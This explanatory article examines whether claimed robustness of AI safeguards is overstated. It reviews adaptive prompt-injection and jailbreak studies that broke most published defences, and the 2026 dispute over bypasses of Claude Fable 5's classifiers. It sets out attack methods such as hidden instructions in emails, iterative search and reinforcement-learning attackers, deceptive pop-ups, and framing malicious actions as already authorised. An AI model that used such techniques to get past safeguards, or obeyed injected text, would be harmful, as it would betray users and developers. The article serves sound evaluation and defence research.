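# Overconfidence in estimates of how robust AI safety measures are

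## What does it mean to be overconfident about a safety measure?

Some people use large language models to seek help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the models sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. A *safety measure*, or safeguard, is anything that a developer adds to an AI system to prevent such misuse or harmful behaviour. Its *robustness* is how well it keeps working under attack, heavy use or changed conditions. Developers and outside evaluators try to break these safeguards and then publicly report how well they held, sometimes as a percentage and sometimes just with the word "robust". Such a statement is overconfident if it overstates the safeguard's robustness or gives a more precise estimate than the testing supports.

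### The safeguards and the test

Some safeguards are built into the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers remove dangerous material from the training data, reward answers that human raters approve of, and train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to refuse them. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters check requests and answers and block harmful ones, often using a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Monitors check the model's internal computation or written reasoning for warning signs. A sandbox limits what the model can access, and for grave decisions a human may have to approve each step. Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

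*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two main sorts of attack on these safeguards by whose wishes the attacker defies. In a *jailbreak*, the user works against the developer by prompting the model in a way that gets past its safeguards. (A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests.) In a *prompt injection*, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, to turn it away from the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that orders the reader to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and if the attack works, an AI agent that a user has asked to summarise the inbox will read the text and forward the messages.

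*Red-teaming* is testing by people or programs that try to make the safety measure fail. It began mainly as a search for weaknesses, but evaluators increasingly use it to produce numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for jailbreaks. The evaluator collects a set of harmful requests. An attacker, human or automatic, rewrites each request or changes the model's settings to get an answer. The protected model responds, and a *judge*, either a person or another model, decides whether the response counts as a safety failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack gets past the safety measure. If the attacker gets forbidden answers to 12 of 200 requests, the rate is 6%.

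The "or" in that definition joins two different measures. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name suggests a share of attacks, but most published rates are the share of *goals* that the attacker reached, often after many tries at each. If a request has a probability *p* of succeeding on any one try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a request that works one time in a hundred, 392 tries bring this to 98%, so the rate reported for the same safeguard depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts tries or goals.

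Anthropic's document reports both counts for one test. The security company Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1 with 200 attempts per scenario. It succeeded on 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). Someone could truthfully report either number as how often prompt injection works on this model. Together, the two numbers also show that the weakness is spread unevenly across scenarios. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine held.

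### Robust against whom?

A safeguard is robust against a particular attacker with a particular budget in a particular setting. If any of these changes, the attack success rate can change too.

A robustness estimate depends first on what the attacker knows. A *static attack* comes from a fixed, earlier collection, and the evaluator runs it unchanged against every defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The literature uses "adaptive" for two different things, and *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents against prompt injection, gives them separate names. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises the attack after seeing the responses to each try. An attacker may know the design but never revise the attack, or may revise it hundreds of times without knowing what the defence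 is. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), even the static attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, and an attacker is adaptive only by watching and revising. Gray Swan's program falls between the usual categories, since it had tuned itself on the test scenarios but never on Fable 5.1. A statement that a defence withstood adaptive attacks therefore doesn't establish whether the attacker knew how the defence worked, revised the attack between tries, or did both.

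Attackers also differ in what they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the whole model, including its parameters and internal states, from those who see only the scores it assigns to possible outputs and those who see only the finished text.

Researchers disagree about how to treat the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They grant that cryptography also relies on computations being difficult, but they don't think a defence has that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) treats the attacker's effort as worth measuring. The standard rate counts a success as one whether it took a single query or the entire budget, so the paper proposes a rate that gives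 less credit to a success the more steps it took. The better choice arguably depends on the harm. If one leaked answer could contribute to a catastrophe, the difficulty of getting it offers little reassurance. For fraud or spam, where the attacker has to make a profit, making attacks more expensive may be most of what a safeguard can do.

Test conditions can bias the result in either direction. Anthropic calls the conditions of its coding test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the system they are targeting, and each repeated attempt raises their chance of detection. The 9.26% also comes from a run without the detectors for injected instructions that Anthropic uses in many of its products. For both reasons, the figure may make the product look weaker than it is. But an attacker who had trained against Fable 5.1 itself might have done better. The rate alone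 does not show which of these effects is larger.

A claim that a safeguard is "robust" therefore can't be checked unless it specifies the attacker, budget and setting. In November 2026 Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block fewer requests, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays the company's statement that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. As relayed, the statement specifies none of these, so a later test could neither confirm nor refute it. By contrast, *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that transforms each prompt before the model reads it, makes a modest claim that another team could test. The paper distinguishes an attacker who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows it exists but not which rule it applies, and one who knows the rule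 and can optimise against it. Its experiments measure only the first, and it expressly claims no robustness against the third.

### Average case and worst case

*Average-case* robustness is how well a safeguard holds across a typical mix of requests and attackers, while *worst-case* robustness is how well it holds against the strongest attacker it might face. A safeguard can do very well on the first and very badly on the second if, for instance, it stops every common jailbreak but fails completely against a rare one.

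Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs evidence about the worst case, because a system with excellent average performance can still have rare and severe failures. He adds that such research must demonstrate an absence. One sonnet is enough to show that a model can write sonnets, but an evaluator who wants to show that nobody can make it explain how to build a weapon would have to rule out every possible way of asking. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can rule them all out for a general-purpose system.

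A worst-case figure can only reflect the strongest attack that the testers found, and the strongest attack that exists is at least as strong. Unless a judging error or an unrealistic test setting pushes the other way, the figure will tend to overstate the safeguard's robustness, even if the evaluator is honest, and an evaluator who doesn't allow for this will be too optimistic. An average-case figure doesn't have this bias as long as the test requests resemble real ones, because chance may push it up or down. It is also more useful for some purposes, such as predicting how often ordinary users will run into harmful answers. But a reader who mistakes an average-case figure for a worst-case one can become overconfident in the safeguard.

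### Overestimation and overprecision

The rate an evaluator observes describes only one test. Chouldechova and colleagues separate such descriptive statements from inferential claims, which generalise from the test to the wider population of requests and attacks it is supposed to represent. Overconfidence comes from the inference, and it can take two forms.

*Overestimation* means giving a central estimate of robustness that is too favourable. Since the attack success rate counts the safety measure's failures, an evaluator who overestimates robustness states a rate that is too low. *Overprecision* means stating a range of uncertainty that is too narrow.

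An evaluator can be overprecise without overestimating robustness. Suppose an evaluator tests ten safeguards and estimates that each has an attack success rate of about 10%, with 90% confidence that the rate lies between 8% and 12%. Much larger tests, with the same kind of attacker and the same budget, later put the true rates at 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 16 and 18%. These average exactly 10%, so the evaluator has not overestimated robustness overall. Yet only two of the ten rates, 9% and 11%, lie within the stated range. At 90% confidence, about nine should. The evaluator's *calibration*, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true, is very poor. (Psychologists who study expert judgement measure calibration in much the same way.) Whoever deploys the safeguard with the 18% rate therefore believes that 12% is about as bad as it could be.

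If the evaluator had instead estimated 4% for every safeguard, with a range from 0 to 20%, all ten true rates would lie inside the range, but the central estimate would still be too favourable by six percentage points on average. An evaluator who overestimates has to correct the central estimate, while one who is overprecise has to widen the range. The range is often too narrow because it allows only for chance in the choice of test requests, and not for the judge's mistakes or the attacks that nobody tried.

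### What would show a systematic bias

One over-optimistic claim shows only that one evaluator was wrong. To show that robustness claims are *systematically* too favourable, a researcher would first have to choose a set of claims in advance, without regard to how they are likely to fare. The set could be every robustness claim that developers published in a given year, or a random sample of them. The researcher would then put each safeguard through a later, harder test and report all the results, including those where the attack failed. Most of the errors would also have to be in the favourable direction. If twenty independent claims were equally likely to err in either direction, fifteen or more would turn out too favourable only about one time in fifty. Twenty claims that share a judge or a set of requests would be weaker evidence, because they are not independent.

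A higher failure rate on a harder test does not by itself show that the original claim was overconfident. An attacker who can use everything in the original test and more will rarely do worse, so the measured rate tends to rise even if the claim was accurate about the attacks it covered. The comparison is fair only if the claim extended to the stronger attacker, or if the people who made it recorded beforehand what failure rate they expected on the harder test. Such a forecast can be wrong in either direction, so the comparison would also identify evaluators who expected too many failures. The harder test also needs scrutiny, because it can make an accurate claim look overconfident if its judge marks harmless answers as failures or its testers switch off safeguards that the claim included.

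For the same reasons, a handful of broken defences does not establish a bias, however badly they failed. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, which they picked to cover a wide range of techniques. That suits their purpose of exposing weak evaluation, but it does not make the twelve a random sample. Researchers also have reasons to attack defences they expect to beat, and a month of failed attacks makes a less attractive paper than a success. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as a kind of existence proof. One working attack can refute a claim that a defence holds against everybody, but it gives little information about claims nobody has tested.

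A study of overconfidence could use the sampling method from a study that Navaie has preregistered. His protocol calls for a stratified random sample of at least 30 papers on alignment (the problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of capable AI systems compatible with human values), with two people coding each paper on five yes-or-no markers. So far he has reported a pilot of ten papers that he coded alone. The markers record how a paper presents its evidence, such as whether it reports worst-case results, but not whether its claims are correct. To test the claims, a study of overconfidence would have to add a new attack on every safeguard in the sample.

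## Do published defences hold up when attackers adapt to them?

Several research teams have retested published defences using attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences failed. Against many of them, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas static attacks had rarely succeeded. The main exceptions restrict what an AI agent can do instead of relying on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, but researchers have tested these far less thoroughly.

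### The earlier history with images

Much the same thing happened earlier with image classifiers. In the 2010s researchers found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and began to publish defences. The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. Some defences hid or scrambled this gradient, which made the attack fail, but other search methods could still find the mistakes. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this pattern and broke seven defences from a single conference, as Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers test robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and others published further adaptive attacks on such defences in 2020.

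In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that language-model researchers have forgotten this history. Most now test a defence with static attacks or with a generic attack program that they don't adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. They credit one method from that period with real robustness. It trains the classifier on attacks that are recomputed against the classifier as it learns, and it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

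### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. The twelve defences they studied use four techniques.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks in text.

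The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel shows incoming text to a second model and asks it to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text. If the word doesn't come back, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes any of the same actions.

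The attacks came from four families: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red-teaming. In all four, the attacker proposes texts, scores them and revises the most promising ones. The gradient-based method uses the model's internals to choose which words to swap. In reinforcement learning, a language model is trained to write attacks that score well. In the search, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The team used the attacks it expected to work best against each defence. It also checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge probably explain little of the result.

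For the human attacks, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, participants wrote text for an agent to come across during a task and watched its reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automatic search, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

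### What the adaptive attacks achieved

The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking and travel tasks and meets hidden instructions along the way. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their search. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The same method succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, and on a standard set of harmful requests it reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. (The gradient-based method reached 96% against RPO.)

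The team ran both AgentDojo's standard static attack and its own search against the other seven defences. The table shows the attack success rates on two of the four models in this test.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
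| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the study's best-known comparison, static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from testing Spotlighting on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. Even without Spotlighting, static attacks on this model succeeded only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against static attacks, lowering their success rate from 30% to 28%.

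The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly how a static test can mislead. The static attack never succeeded on this model, even with no defence, so a developer who tested any defence on it would have measured perfect robustness even if the defence did nothing.

In the same columns, some of the defences appear to help. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, but in only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, which fits most of their results but not the one for Spotlighting. The search's results vary a good deal from run to run, and they ran it only once per scenario, but with about 80 scenarios a gap of 28 points is unlikely to be luck alone. They also believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they did not test this, and their forecast could itself be overconfident.

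In the contest's MELON challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. Attackers still broke MELON because enough of them kept trying, but it made each attempt much less likely to succeed. These rates are hard to interpret, though. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because people of different skill worked on the two versions of the challenge.

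### Re-tests by other teams

Earlier in 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for each of eight prompt-injection defences and broke all eight. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined five defences, including two that Nasr and colleagues later attacked, and found that the developers of several defences had tested mainly with one injected command, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. A model can learn to ignore that command without learning to resist others.

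Jia and colleagues measured how well a defended model carried out the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under adaptive attack, models with StruQ scored between 0.80 and about 1.00, and models with a related defence, SecAlign, scored 0.46 on one set of tasks and 0.88 on another (results relayed by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). The developers of both defences had reported scores near zero.

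Two further tests, both from 2026, concern agents that browse the web. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to recognise them. They then attacked their own detector while it screened pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An attacking program revised the injection after each failure, making up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

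BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original pages, but it helped less as attackers made more attempts. It cut the attack success rate by about two thirds for a single attempt (from 4.0% to 1.4%), about a quarter for eight attempts (from 78.9% to 60.4%) and a tenth for 64 attempts (from 93.6% to 84.2%). The detection figure was accurate for the original pages but a poor guide to the risk, because the agent resisted 96% of those pages without a detector, and nearly all the attacks that beat the protected agent were on pages that the detector had let through. The detector raised attackers' average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

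The other test, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in or prove that one is human, but lead to a page or download that the attacker controls. It covered 21 combinations of defences with two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attacking program that knew how each defence worked refined each pop-up over at most ten rounds, and the refined pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

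Adaptation explains only a small part of that average. In 16 of the 21 combinations, the pop-ups already succeeded at least 87% of the time before any refinement. Several of the defences had reduced successful attacks to nearly zero on an older benchmark, where the pop-ups stated the malicious task openly, so changing the style of attack was enough to get past them.

Adaptation had its clearest effect on SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in the screenshot. The attack success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for the agent with the extra page information, and from 24.3% to 78.3% for the screenshot-only agent. SnapGuard's strong initial results were partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on the image's visual complexity, which the plain borders in many of the test screenshots set off. The attacking program could change the page's background.

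Zhang and colleagues also retrained one of the detectors on their own pop-ups. The retrained detector stopped every attack, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. The pre-retraining rates they report are for the unrefined pop-ups, so the retrained detector also appears to have been tested on static attacks. An attacker who adapted to it might do better.

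Even a static test can give different results if its cases are new. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attacks succeeded on a selection of existing benchmark cases, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a defence called PromptArmor and 20% with another called MELON. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, MELON did worse than no defence by only one case, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

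### Defences outside the model

All the defences that failed in these tests rely on a model to resist or recognise malicious text. Progent instead relies on ordinary program code, which checks each action an agent tries to take with a tool, such as sending a message or moving money, and blocks it if a list of rules doesn't allow it. The code applies the rules even if malicious text has misled the agent. However, a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so an attacker could still get through by misleading that model.

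Narisetty and colleagues targeted that weak point. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step so that the rule-writing model might permit it. On AgentDojo, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. With Progent in place, the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks.

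This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The attacker used one handwritten template and never revised it after a failure. The template also did worse than the standard attack, so a sensible attacker would have used the standard one instead. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. The better attack in each of the three simulated applications succeeded 4.8% of the time on average. One of the three adds nothing to the comparison, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. The test covered only eight user tasks per application and one small model, and nobody tried an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

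The study's 2.6% figure also looks more precise than it is. Its margin of ±0.04 percentage points describes only how much the result varied when the team ran the same tasks three times with the model's randomness turned down. This shows that the test is repeatable, but not how far the rate might move with other tasks, other models or a better attack. A reader who took the margin for the uncertainty about Progent's robustness would be far too sure of the figure. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on the same principle, acknowledge these limits and call the result a preliminary data point. In their test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

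*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment. An attacking program tried to extract secrets from protected models and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, launching more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, held up, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks. But the task suited the filter because the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for, whereas no comparably simple check can tell whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon.

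### Do these failures show a systematic bias?

Almost every defence that relied on a model did worse when the attacker adapted. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because an attacker with more freedom will usually do better and the studies are not independent (StruQ and PromptGuard appear in more than one).

Whether a defence's failure shows overconfidence also depends on what its developers claimed. MetaSecAlign's 2% may have been an accurate report of a static test, in which case only a reader who took it as a forecast for adaptive attackers would have been overconfident. Data Sentinel's developers reported near-zero misses against some adaptive attacks, so its failure counts against their claim. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, likewise reported attack success below 1% and described their defence as robust to attacks designed to get around it. The 7.5% in *The Devil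 is in the Context* is some reason for doubt, but it rests on about three successful attacks, none of them adaptive. People who make these claims often know the problem well. Three of *PromptArmor*'s authors also worked on the critical evaluation by Jia and colleagues, published the same year.

One objection is that researchers attack the defences they expect to break. Nasr and colleagues did leave out a group of defences for roughly this reason. Systems such as CaMeL fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add new steps, and the team expected its attack to fail in most of its scenarios. If the team had included the three such systems it named and all three had held, twelve of fifteen defences would have failed. The team adds that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. *The Devil is in the Context*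 gives this some support, since CaMeL let through only 2.5% of the new attacks but scored just 27.5% on the study's measure of useful work.

The study also tested work by members of the attacking team. One had co-authored StruQ, and another had written the description of Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. But image research gives a better answer to the objection that the study picked easy targets. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended image classifiers with one fixed set of four attacks. Talluri reports that they found lower robustness than the developers had in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A set that large leaves less room for picking easy targets. And because Croce and Hein didn't tune their attacks to each defence, they could easily have done worse than the developers' own tests. Their results are good evidence that published estimates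 for image classifiers tended to be too optimistic. The typical error was also much smaller than a jump from 1% to 95%, so the most dramatic cases are probably a poor guide to the average one. There is still no comparable survey of language-model defences.

The attackers needed only small budgets in practice, which counters a second complaint, that their budgets are unlimited. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one, and attackers broke SnapGuard within ten rounds. The medians for GPT-5 Mini were higher, at up to 110 queries, and they leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded.

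The objection about attackers' access to information is harder to dismiss. The search against the classifiers received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, while somebody who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually learns nothing. On one model, full details of how MELON worked raised the search's success rate against it from 76% to 95%. But even 76% would be a serious failure, and an attacker can develop attacks on a different model first. When Zhang and colleagues refined pop-ups against one model and used them unchanged on two others behind the same defences, average success rates were between 84% and 95%. The objection is strongest where an attacker gets few attempts and each failure risks detection, which are also the conditions in which BrowseSafe-Guard helped most.

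Finally, academic prototypes differ from the systems that companies deploy, though the two overlap. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, and Jia and colleagues note that GPT-4o Mini uses a defence called Instruction Hierarchy, which they found vulnerable even to existing attacks. Google's researchers tried several published defences on Gemini 2.0 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), so developers do consider defences from the literature. But a re-test can make a defence look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, replaced the model inside one defence with a small one they chose themselves, and its developers' version might have done better. Most of these experiments also test one defence at a time, often on a small model, while a company can combine several safeguards, watch for repeated attempts and ban the accounts responsible.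 The rates above 90% are therefore not estimates of how often attacks on deployed products succeed.

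## Do the safeguards of deployed models live up to their makers' claims?

In the best-documented case of 2026, most of a developer's specific claims about its safeguards held up, but the claims covered less than a casual reader might assume. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing shows only that those testers failed to find one. By the end of 2025, British government experts had jailbroken every model whose safeguards they had tested, in one case within about ten minutes.

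### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so the company offered it in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the general public. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

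In its launch post, Anthropic called these safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and described several tests. In an external bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. In a test on a set of hacking tasks, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress, but nobody tried to evade them.

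But the post also reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic added that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks altogether, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

Hours of testing are a poor measure of how robust safeguards are. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in a thousand hours of work, while a few specialists got part of the way to one in a short time. Someone who read only the first result would have been overconfident in the safeguards.

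### Amazon's report and the export order

Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted the administration that night or the next morning. On Friday 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

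Accounts of Amazon's findings differ. The sources who spoke to Axios described access to parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, described a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon declined to discuss the matter.

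Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the sort of question that software defenders normally ask.

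In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to recognise Amazon's technique.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The claim is precise enough for another team to check, but it concerns one known attack. Like the static tests of academic defences, it does not show how well the classifier would work against someone who altered the technique in response. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

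### Which claim failed?

Amazon's finding did not refute the claim about universal jailbreaks, because the reported technique worked only for a narrow kind of request. It was also consistent with the outside partner's result, which covered single requests and 30 known techniques, and with the test in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks.

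The exploit code is weaker evidence that the safeguards failed. Anthropic classes jailbreaks as universal, narrow but harmful, or minor, with minor ones unlocking only requests that it blocks as a precaution. It counts everything reported against Fable 5 by the end of June as minor. But in a later post on what the classifiers should stop, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the one demonstration seems to be something the classifiers should have stopped, even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

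The fact that weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing very dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the safeguard worked. A safeguard that lets through something trivial might also let through something dangerous. Amazon's technique might have failed on the difficult vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, and Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability of that kind, but other models' success on the easy vulnerabilities doesn't show whether it would have failed on the difficult ones.

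The claim that the safeguards were "robust enough" is harder to assess because it combines an estimate of their strength with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The administration judged the risk differently. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident", but mainly complained that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. This criticism is about how Anthropic reacted to evidence, so it could be fair even if every number in the launch post was accurate.

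The government may have made the opposite mistake. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about the report, officials greatly underestimated the safeguards' robustness by treating a minor bypass as though it had disabled them entirely. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the company had an interest in presenting the researchers' view favourably.

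A second alleged jailbreak raised the question of what counts as one. In launch week, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots with material on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that Fable 5 had not produced some of these outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It conceded that the model could be coaxed past its own refusals, but distinguished this from getting past the separate classifiers. No independent tester appears to have confirmed Pliny's claim, and at the end of June Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

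Anthropic's distinction is reasonable, since the classifiers are its main protection against the most serious misuse. But a developer that decides which bypasses count as jailbreaks only after they happen can always claim there were none. That claim is more informative if the developer publishes its definition of a jailbreak beforehand.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the episode, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, working with companies that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic describes it as an early draft. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four questions:

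- *Capability gain*: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models?
- *Breadth*: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does the technique work?
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily could an attacker learn of the technique?

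The reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the vulnerability. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could match what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0 too.

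A common scale would have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to discuss how bad the finding was. But the scale rates the danger of a particular finding, not the robustness of the safeguard. The rating of an unchanged jailbreak can fall because other companies release better models. A developer with ten CJS-0 findings may have an excellent safeguard, or its testers may have stopped once they had shown that something got through.

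### How long does a clean record last?

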